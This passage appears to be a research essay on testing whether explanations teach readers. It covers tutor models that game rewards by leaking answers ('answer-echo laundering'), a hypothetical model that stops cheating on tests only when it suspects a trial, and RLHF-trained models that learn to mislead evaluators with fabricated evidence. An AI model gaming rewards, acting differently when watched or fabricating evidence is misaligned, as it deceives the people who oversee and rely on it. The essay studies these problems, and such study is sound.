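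The leakage rate also depends heavily on the judge. In this study, the untrained model in the table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaked the solution in 29% of conversations. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) later tested the same model with a different judge model and somewhat different problems and instructions, and found that it leaked the solution in 93%. A developer who reports a low leakage rate therefore needs to say exactly what counts as a leak.

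### Changing the problem and hiding the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues changed the test to try to remove the advantage a tutor gains by telling the student the answer. Their tutor, EDUARDO, learns from conversations with the same student model, Llama-3.1-8B. After each conversation, the student is tested on a new problem with the same structure as the one they discussed, so repeating the first answer earns no credit. For example, if they discussed the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the new problem might be to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50.

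The program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" before the student model attempts the new problem 16 times. The student still sees its own messages, so the tutor can raise the score only by getting the student to write down something useful.

The conversation must also meet two pass/fail conditions, which another language model judges. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution. A tutor breaks the second condition if it names the key method before the student has made an attempt, even in a question. The tutor may still demonstrate the idea on a different example.

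The reward starts from the normalised gain, comparing the student model's success on the new problem with and without tutoring. If the student does worse after tutoring, the program uses the raw gain instead. The reward is then

gain × γ if the conversation passes both conditions and the gain is positive

gain if it passes both conditions and the gain is zero or negative

−0.2 if it fails either condition

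The factor γ equals 1 if the tutor's messages and private reasoning stay within a length limit, and shrinks as they exceed it. Suppose tutoring raises the student's success rate from 25% to 55%. The gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, and a tutor that stays within the limit receives all of it. A tutor that gives away the solution receives −0.2, however well the student does.

To see what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained a small version of EDUARDO four times, leaving out one part in each of three runs.

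| Training method | Normalised gain | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies preferred to a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two pass/fail conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without a new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gains are almost identical, although the tutor trained without the pass/fail conditions gave away the solution about twice as often. The preferences in the last column come from a scoring model, so they are ratings of the teaching, not evidence of learning. The 13% is unreliable because many of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message cannot leak anything.

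Tutors kept telling students the solution because doing so did not affect the reward. A student model that has copied the method into its own messages can still use it after the tutor's messages are removed. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and then ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors sent messages with almost no content and were rewarded for progress the student made alone.

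The new problem and the hidden text removed much of the benefit of handing over the solution, but nothing in training discouraged it until the pass/fail conditions were added. Even with those conditions, the small tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. The largest version did so in only 9%, but this was no better than the same model before training. The comparison used one training run for each method, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures.

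The reward also discouraged teaching whose benefits would come later. After training, requests for students to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the largest EDUARDO model's teaching moves, but the model stopped assigning independent work. Such work could help a student over several lessons, whereas the reward covered only one problem. Dropping independent work for this reason is like writing a leaflet that covers only the tested points.

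These defences do not carry over directly to a fixed text. Someone reading a leaflet has no messages of their own to keep, so hiding every word would leave nothing to test. The researcher could instead take the leaflet away after reading and let readers answer from memory or from notes they made while reading. The rule against handing over solutions would also be too strict, because textbooks often teach by working through a problem in full. Forbidding solutions to the test problems would be enough.

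### When the simulated student does not need the explanation

A simulated student that already knows the subject may succeed despite a bad explanation, which removes the incentive to write a good one. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a model to comment on chess mistakes. Each comment addressed a real player's mistake. A simulated student read the comment and chose another move in the same position, and a chess engine scored the improvement.

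The student was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in one version of the training and a much smaller model, trained on the records of 100 human players, in another. Chess players then rated the comments without knowing which tutor had written each one.

| Tutor | Comments without a misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (out of 5) | Fit to the student (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
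| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student was slightly less accurate than the tutor without such training, with 53 accurate comments out of 74 compared with 56. Chance could easily explain that gap, although the raters also found more severe errors in the GPT-5.4 version. One plausible cause is that a capable student model can find a better move even when the comment puts a bishop on the wrong square, so the tutor gets the same reward for a false description as for a true one.

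StudentSim's result, 67 accurate comments out of 74, looks much more impressive. But Yang and colleagues added two checks to that version of the reward only, a penalty for comments that misdescribed the board and a bonus for the intended teaching style. The better simulated student may have helped, but the penalty is a simpler explanation for the gain in accuracy. A fair comparison would add the same two checks to the reward that used GPT-5.4.

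This reward has the same weakness as the 2025 mathematics tutor's, since the student tries the same position again with the comment in view. In separate tests, StudentSim found the recommended move 99.6% of the time when a tutor explained the correction directly, compared with 76.5% when the tutor only asked guiding questions. Training only on whether the student finds the move would tend to favour comments that name it. A chess comment is a single message, so this weakness applies to written explanations as much as to tutoring.

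### Which defences work against which routes

No single precaution deals with all five ways of raising scores.

| Route to a higher score | Hidden questions | Independent question writers | Transfer problems | Delayed tests | Separate accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the tested answers | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Covering only tested points | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Only if it checks for omissions |
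| Dropping caveats | No | If they ask about caveats | If the problem depends on one | No | Only if it checks for omissions |
| Writing the test to fit the text | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Adding practice questions | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Hiding the questions prevents a writer from deliberately planting the answers, but a developer who scores hundreds of drafts on the same hidden quiz and keeps the best will still tend to end up with one that suits that quiz. Drawing different questions from a large bank for each round makes this less likely, and the final comparison needs questions that no earlier round has used. A writing model can also predict obvious questions, since almost any quiz about positive mammograms will include one about the chance of cancer.

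The question writer for a leaflet test could work without seeing the leaflets, as in the Harvard physics experiment, and use a doctor's list of what patients need to know and do. This is the best protection against a test that fits one text, and the test may then also cover caveats. For example, a question about a woman who has found a lump would reveal the error in a leaflet that applies the 7.8% figure to everyone. If the question writer works from one of the leaflets instead, being independent of its author does not help much.

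Stating the answer to one problem does not help readers solve a transfer problem, because an answer such as 7.8% for one disease is wrong for another. Transfer problems are less effective against practice questions, which can drill a procedure that readers then apply to any problem of the same form. Asking about a negative result instead of a positive one would show whether readers can do more than repeat the steps. In EDUARDO's case, using a new problem did not stop the tutor from giving away answers. That may matter less for a leaflet, since a worked answer takes up space but does not prevent the reader from learning the method.

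A delayed test gives no benefit for answers that readers remember only long enough to write down. However, after a week readers may remember a striking number better than a method, so the delayed test should also include new problems. If practice questions produce a lasting advantage that extends to points the questions did not cover, there is little reason to call it gaming.

An accuracy check is meant to catch problems that readers' scores can miss entirely, but it has to look for omissions as well as errors, because every sentence in a leaflet can still be true after its author has removed all the caveats. Passing the check should also be a requirement, as it was for EDUARDO. If accuracy were one score among several, a good explanation elsewhere in the text could offset a dangerous mistake.

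Passing such a check does not guarantee accuracy. In the comparison of the small EDUARDO tutors, a judge rated factual correctness at 4.19 out of 5 with the two conditions and 3.43 without them, so the conditions helped but did not prevent every error. A check for omissions also depends on what the checker knows. A checker who does not know that the 1% figure applies only to routine screening will approve a leaflet telling a woman with a lump that her chance of cancer is 7.8%.

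## Texts beyond the reader when the answers can be checked independently

An accuracy check catches only the errors the checker can recognise, which is a problem when a model's explanations go beyond what any available checker understands. Readers' performance can still be informative, because people can get better at a task without being able to judge the text they learned from.

Suppose a model finds a faint pattern on mammograms that radiologists have overlooked, and writes a guide to it. Radiologists can't tell from reading the guide whether the pattern matters. To test the guide, trainees could be split into two groups. One would study 50 old mammograms with their biopsy results, and the other would study the same material plus the guide. Both groups would then say which of 100 new mammograms showed cancer. If the trainees with the guide got significantly more right, the guide helped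 them, regardless of what they or their teachers thought of it.

This argument holds only if there is a source of correct answers outside the text, such as the biopsies, and the skill is within the reader's reach. If using the pattern meant weighing 300 measurements at once, a perfectly accurate guide would produce no gain, so a failed test does not show that the guide is wrong. A successful test also does not show that everything in the guide is right. If the guide attributed the pattern to blood vessels when scar tissue causes it, trainees who looked for the pattern would do just as well.

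### Michie's criterion

In 1988, Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, proposed a standard for learning programs that depends on this kind of test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises its three grades. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they could by studying the data alone.

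The comparison with the data alone is the demanding part. Trainees who see 50 mammograms with biopsy results will learn something without any guide, and a simple before-and-after test would credit the guide with that learning too. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore define the explanatory effect as a difference between two groups:

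explanatory effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Both groups study examples of the skill, but only one also studies an explanation based on what the program learned from those examples. A group's accuracy is its average score on new cases. The effect is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it, so scores of 70% and 60% give an effect of +0.10. A negative effect means the explanation lowered accuracy.

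### A rule that people could use but not find

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment in which a program met Michie's criterion. The program, Metagol, uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. One such rule is that X is related to Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y, which most people would recognise as the definition of a grandparent.

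The main test used relations of the same form in a chemistry setting, with coded names that gave no hint of their meaning. Participants could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply the definition that Metagol had learned. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained. If so, a reader test can work for texts whose content readers could not have produced themselves.

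The participants were well prepared for this kind of explanation. In slides about the research, Muggleton and colleagues describe them as 43 cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in Prolog, the language of Metagol's rules. Someone can also answer every question correctly by following a definition line by line, without knowing why the relation matters, so the experiment is better evidence of task success than of deep understanding.

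### Explanations that made players worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested explanations of strategy for a game in which an exhaustive search of possible moves can identify the correct answers. They first used noughts and crosses with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played too well to improve. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, in which a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

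Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more. Everyone saw the correct moves during training, but one group also received words and pictures explaining the program's strategy. For a win in two moves, the rule was to choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other.

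The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. Explanations made no significant difference to wins in one move, which need little explaining, but helped with wins in two moves (p = 0.028). On wins in three moves, the groups started level, but scores in the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues concluded that these explanations left people worse off than learning on their own. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, because only the harm would pass a strict correction for testing three kinds of question (p < 0.017).

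The three-move rule asks a player to create one pair, anticipate the block and then apply the two-move rule to the position that results. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". It must be simple enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. They measure the difficulty of learning a rule by the number of rules of the same size that a learner might have to consider:

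mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic concepts and j the maximum number of conditions in a clause. With the values used, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, there are 32ⁿ possibilities. That is about 1,000 for a rule with two clauses, about a million for one with four, and 34 billion for the three-move rule, which has seven.

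They estimated that the online participants could manage two clauses and that a small group of students could manage four. But they took those limits from participants' written descriptions of their strategies in the same experiment, so the theory still needs a test on new people and new rules. It is easier to accept that a complicated rule can do harm than to accept the exact formula, because a player who remembers half of the rule may apply it confidently where common sense would have done better.

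Teaching in stages may bring a harder skill within reach. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people with no programming background learned to arrange objects by weight using a balance. Those who learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort a jumbled one did better than those who learned the tasks in the opposite order. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Explanations of merging also helped people when they went on to sort. A test of one difficult text may therefore underestimate what the same readers could learn from a series of easier ones.

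### Model-written explanations of fault-finding

People wrote the explanations in these experiments, or the templates for them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. The explanations taught how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. If any one of eight parts could be faulty, a test that splits them in half always leaves four suspects, while a test of a single part usually leaves seven.

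The score for each choice was the information that the test would provide on average. If a test separates a fraction *p* of the suspects from the rest, this is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The even split provides 1 bit of information, and the one-against-seven split provides 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best test available in each question earned 1. The answer key therefore came from a calculation that did not depend on the explanations.

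A logic program learned the strategy from example circuits. Two coding models described its rules in plain English, a reasoning model combined the descriptions into one explanation, and three models rated the results. The researchers then read the top quarter and selected explanations that were technically correct. This step mattered because some highly rated explanations of one task did not account for the circuit's structure.

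After excluding six slow participants, the study had 144 people. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All three groups then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, which all call for the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists).

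A trial of this size could have missed a useful benefit. By the earlier sample-size calculation, groups of 40 and 62 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, over three times the effect in Google's trial of simplified texts. The models that wrote the explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much less capable than current ones.

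The experts' explanations did seem to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did better on their first question, those who read the experts' explanations outscored the examples-only group by 1.08 standard deviations on circuits (p = 0.046) and the readers of the models' explanations by 0.97 (p = 0.038). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a single question is a crude way to identify able learners, so the result is tentative but worth testing in another trial.

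The ratings give reason for caution about using model judges in place of tests with learners. The judges preferred the models' explanations to the handwritten templates from the island and sorting experiments, even though some of those templates had improved people's performance. They said the templates had too little context and depth. Ai and colleagues think the extra detail the judges rewarded burdened learners. However, the judges did not choose between the models' explanations and the experts', because they used the experts' versions as reference answers.

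### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The people in these experiments were mostly beginners learning what experts already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some of the world's best chess players something no person knew. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

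AlphaZero considers many continuations from a position and prefers one. The researchers recorded the activity inside its neural network along the preferred continuation and along worse ones. They then looked for a list of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the preferred continuation a higher weighted total of activity than the worse ones at every step. They treated each such list as a candidate concept, and any other position where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's choice as an example of that concept.

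Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To find teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games described them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

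Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or gave them a written explanation.

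| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square, and three moves later could sacrifice its queen. One grandmaster called an idea from the same concept useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what unites the examples of this concept. The grandmaster who studied it still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.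 Four puzzles are too few to prove anything alone, but the result illustrates how people might improve at something that neither they nor their teachers can put into words.

The overall improvement is less certain than the paper suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But any whole-number changes that match these counts and this average have a standard error of at least 0.32. The narrowest possible 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, which still excludes zero. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because all 13 results came from only four people.

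The study also had no separate control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles rewarded surprising moves, and started to look for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. Their earlier test on the neural network had a good control, and training on a concept's examples worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters random positions with AlphaZero's continuations would have shown whether the concepts mattered for people too.

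Both the lessons and the correct answers came from AlphaZero. A grandmaster scored a point by choosing AlphaZero's move, so if AlphaZero had misjudged a type of position, learning its mistake would have raised the score. The same thing happened with the misprinted mammogram leaflet when the examiner took the answer key from it. AlphaZero is so strong that this is unlikely to explain most of the gain, but a different strong engine could have been used to judge the moves. This would also have given credit for good moves that AlphaZero did not choose.

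### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics can provide a better answer key than chess. When a program has checked every step of a formal proof, readers do not have to decide whether the theorem is true. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

A correct proof can still be a poor explanation. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Mathematicians could verify each line, but the proof gave them little sense of why the result was true, and several later worked on more readable versions. A model might also attach a misleading prose explanation to a sound formal proof, and the proof checker would not detect the problem.

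Readers' success on variants of a theorem could test how well a text explains the original proof. Suppose a text proves that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. The proof starts by assuming that there are only finitely many. Multiplying their product by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a number that also leaves a remainder of 3. A product of numbers that each leave a remainder of 1 also leaves 1, so the new number must have a prime factor that leaves 3, and that factor cannot be one of the original primes.

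A tester could ask whether the same method works for primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6. It does, with 6 in place of 4. The theorem is also true for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but the method fails there because a number that leaves 1 can have only prime factors that leave 3, as 21 does with 3 and 7. A reader who understands the proof can identify the step that fails, while one who has memorised the steps may apply them anyway.

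A model that can prove a new theorem can often prove variants of it, and a proof checker can confirm those proofs too. Researchers could therefore build an answer key for a theorem that no person yet understood. The questions would need to cover the reasoning as well as the results. In 2012 Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and his co-authors proposed a set of such questions for undergraduates, with tasks including justifying a step, summarising the main idea and using the method elsewhere.

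Tests of this kind have already shown that a plausible way to make a proof clearer did not help students. In 2017 Somali Roy, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock compared an ordinary written proof with a version that added spoken commentary and animations to draw attention to its logic. Students who used the enhanced version did about as well as the others on an immediate test but remembered less later. Eye-tracking in a second study suggested that students put less effort into the enhanced proof when the commentary was not playing.

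Finding readers would be the main difficulty for research mathematics. There may be only a few dozen people in the world with the background to follow a specialised theorem, and each can read it for the first time only once. There are more graduate students, but a text that suits them may spell out steps that specialists don't need.

### What the reader could not absorb

These tests measure the part of a machine's knowledge that people learn. AlphaZero would score 100% on the chess puzzles because its own moves were the answer key. The grandmasters rose from 25% to 47%, a normalised gain of about 0.29, so they closed less than a third of the gap between their first score and AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues had also removed almost all the candidate concepts before anyone saw a puzzle. Some of the removed concepts may have been meaningless, but others may have been real knowledge that was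 too hard to teach with a few examples.

Choosing texts by readers' scores favours knowledge that is easy to pass on. Suppose a model reads mammograms with 95% accuracy. One guide teaches trainees a simple sign that raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%. Another accurately describes everything the model uses, but trainees cannot apply it and stay at 70%. The simple guide is the right choice for the trainees, but they may come to think that the model relies on the simple sign, and a hospital that kept only that guide would have no record of most of what the model uses.

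A researcher can measure what the guide leaves out, without understanding it, by collecting new mammograms that the model classifies correctly and trained readers still get wrong. If those mammograms have something visible in common, a second guide could cover it. If readers keep getting them wrong after several attempts, the researcher can use the biopsies to measure how often the model detects something that people miss, but not to identify what it detects.

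## Texts beyond the reader when nobody holds the answers

Biopsy results can be used to test a guide to reading mammograms, even if no radiologist can judge the guide. A new research question may have no such independent source of answers, so anyone quizzing readers has to take the answers from the text itself.

### Two accounts with the same score

Suppose a company's earlier language models often cheated on programming tasks by altering the tests their code had to pass, but its newest model does so in only 1% of trials. The company has two other models explain the change. According to account A, training gave the new model a general tendency not to cheat. According to account B, the new model avoids cheating only when something suggests that researchers are running a trial, and otherwise cheats as much as the earlier models did. Both accounts fit every result so far, but at most one is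 true.

A researcher randomly assigns readers to one of the two accounts and quizzes each group on the account it read. Both groups answer 85% of the questions correctly. The researcher has learned that both texts convey their content well, but nothing about why the model stopped cheating. Swapping the quizzes wouldn't help, because readers would answer based on the account they read, and those answers would be wrong according to the other account's key.

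A higher score for account A would not settle the matter either. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that A is true after the quiz = odds before × (probability of the score if A is true / probability of the score if A is false)

Readers see the same words, and the researcher uses the same key, whether A is true or false. The readers' scores are therefore equally probable in both cases and do not change the odds that A is true. They could shift the odds a little if true accounts were generally easier to learn, perhaps because they fit better with other things readers know. But a false account can also be easier to learn, because its author is free to leave out awkward results.

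### Where scores level off

Now suppose that account A is true and a more capable model rewrites it, adding a correct and much deeper explanation of what training changed. Readers take in as much as they can and again score 85%. Harder questions can separate two versions when a test is too easy, but they would not here, because readers of both versions would get them wrong.

A developer who trained a writing model on readers' scores would stop getting useful feedback once the model's texts reached this limit. Scores might still rise through answer leakage or luck, but a deeper explanation would no longer raise them.

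The limit can also lead a developer who keeps the higher-scoring text to discard a true explanation in favor of a false one. If the true explanation depends on a concept that readers cannot learn from a text, they may score 60% on it and 85% on a simpler, false one. In the chess study, the researchers could use AlphaZero's moves to measure how much the grandmasters had failed to absorb. An open question has no known answers to compare against, so a low score could mean that the text is too advanced for its readers, badly written or nonsense.

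This could happen in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a method for controlling a superintelligent system might rely on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

Readers may also believe something false because training has taught the writer what convinces them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is trained to predict people's judgments and scores a language model's attempts. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the programs, they used two easy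 tests in place of people's judgments during training.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to do the same for each program. The last two columns below cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
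|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy tests, for programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were right hardly more often than before, but their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fabricated evidence was more believable. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

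A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model had not received the passages. When they repeated the training with a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper does not mention this.

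Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, without human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures probably overstate the effect in a well-built system. But those figures may be more relevant to open questions, because a reward model that lacked the passage could reward only what sounded right. A reader of account A or B is in much the same position. Readers who accept a fabricated statistic will also repeat it on a quiz based on the text.

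### How Wikipedia changed scientific papers

An explanation can influence experts as well as laypeople. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, had doctoral students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. They uploaded a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest. They compared the wording of all 43 with that of journal papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period starting three months after it.

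Later papers moved closer to the uploaded articles than to the others by the equivalent of about one in every 830 meaningful words. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about one word in 2,100 to one in 530. The effect was significant in introductions, results and conclusions, but not in abstracts or methods sections.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that a freely available explanation changes what scientists write. But Thompson and Hanley did not vary whether the articles were true, so an article with a plausible mistake might have changed the wording just as much. They suggest that scientists' use of the articles is a sign that they found them better in some way, but that is another judgment by readers, with the same weakness as approval in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Papers related to the uploaded articles were cited no more or less than papers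 related to the others, but citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is true.

### Predicting results that nobody has yet

A better test is to have readers predict the result of an experiment for which the two accounts imply different results. Suppose researchers plan to remove every sign that a task is a trial. Account A implies that cheating will stay near 1%, while account B implies that it will become common. Before the experiment, readers of each account estimate the probability that cheating will exceed 10%. The researchers can then grade each estimate by its Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if cheating exceeds 10% and 0 otherwise.

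| Account read | Average estimate | Brier score if cheating exceeds 10% | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Here the correct answers come from observing what happens. One result could mislead, so a fair comparison needs many predictions on which the accounts differ. It also needs a group that has read neither account, to show how well people can predict from general knowledge.

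Researchers don't need readers to check predictions that a text states. Readers are useful when they have to work out a prediction that the text does not state, because that tests their understanding as well as the account. A bad score could then mean that the account is false or that the explanation is poor. To find out which, researchers can ask the author beforehand what the account implies. If readers predicted what the account implies and were wrong, the account is at fault. If they predicted something else, they misunderstood it.

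Readers can do little better than guessing on such questions. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the step-by-step text that two models had written while solving simple mathematics problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different. The researchers had already found the answers by removing sentences and rerunning the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models had not written these texts as explanations for readers, so participants might have done better with a text written to explain the model.

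Readers may wait days for a score if the experiment is on a language model, or years if it is on a drug. The main weakness is that a false account can predict well within the range that anyone has tested. For more than a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of planets using Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

A failed prediction may not settle the matter either. If cheating stays at 1%, a defender of account B can reply that the model noticed a sign the researchers had missed. That reply could be right because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, models can pick up clues that a human reviewer would not think to check.

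### Rival authors and more expert readers

The accounts' authors could instead write questions for each other's readers. A's author might ask B's readers about a trial in which the model did not cheat even though nothing suggested it was being tested. If B left out that trial, its readers would struggle to answer. This method takes only a few days and makes it harder to hide awkward evidence.

But the researcher can score only questions on which both authors accept the same answer, and those may not distinguish between the accounts. The authors may also share a mistake. For example, if the new model cheats in a way the company's monitor does not catch, the 1% figure and both accounts are wrong. Shared mistakes are more likely if the same model wrote both accounts.

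A related idea is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests testing debate on questions with known answers, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer beforehand reaches the right one. He doubts that debate would be enough for very difficult material, and suggests that even a large team of average online workers listening to AI debates would be badly placed to evaluate new research in string theory.

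Readers with more expertise can follow harder texts and may notice a conflict with evidence that neither author mentions. Testing them takes no longer than testing anyone else, though recruiting enough of them may take months. An expert who fully understands account B but rejects it may also give answers that are wrong according to B's answer key.

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, neither a background in science nor familiarity with AI was associated with better predictions. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Specialists in language models might do better, but these examples are a reason not to assume that an answer is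 correct because people agree on it.

### Waiting for later research

Researchers could also give some teams account A and others account B, and see whose projects succeed. This comes closest to measuring whether a text is useful to science, but it may take years. The Wikipedia experiment's window of three to nine months may have been too short to detect an effect on methods, because scientists often plan their experiments long before they publish.

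A project's success also depends on talent, money and luck, so the researcher would need many teams. Even then, success might not show whether an account was true, because a false account may prompt a valuable experiment and a true one may lead to nothing for a decade. If one account became popular enough to reach every team, no comparison group would be left. Without random assignment, the better teams might have chosen the better-known text.

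Waiting for later work to correct mistakes works best when the mistakes do little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has progressed despite poor individual judgments because later work corrected them, though less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment research, they argue, the correction might come only after a company had released a dangerous system.

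### Is alignment research as easy to check as capabilities research?

These methods matter for a dispute over whether AI systems could take over alignment research as easily as capabilities research, which aims to extend what AI systems can do. The dispute is largely about whether people can tell good alignment research from bad.

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they check whether a number, such as prediction error, improves. In the second, which he calls "normal science", experiments and mathematics constrain ideas even without a single measure of progress. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can evaluate ideas only by thinking and arguing, at least until after they need the answer. Capabilities research has a lot of the first kind and some of the second.

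Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is normal science too. In one example, researchers trained models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Such experiments run at the speed of computers, and researchers can inspect a model's inner workings more freely than neuroscientists can inspect a brain. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this kind of research. He would then use the automated researchers to improve methods of checking conceptual research, which includes theories of how AI systems might become dangerous and overall arguments that a system is safe.

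Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think that even good experiments require hard judgments about what the results mean. Capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want to improve, but alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to find out whether it would do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Even a task that looks easy to check, such as searching automatically for bad behaviour, involves many decisions about what to look for and how to interpret the findings.

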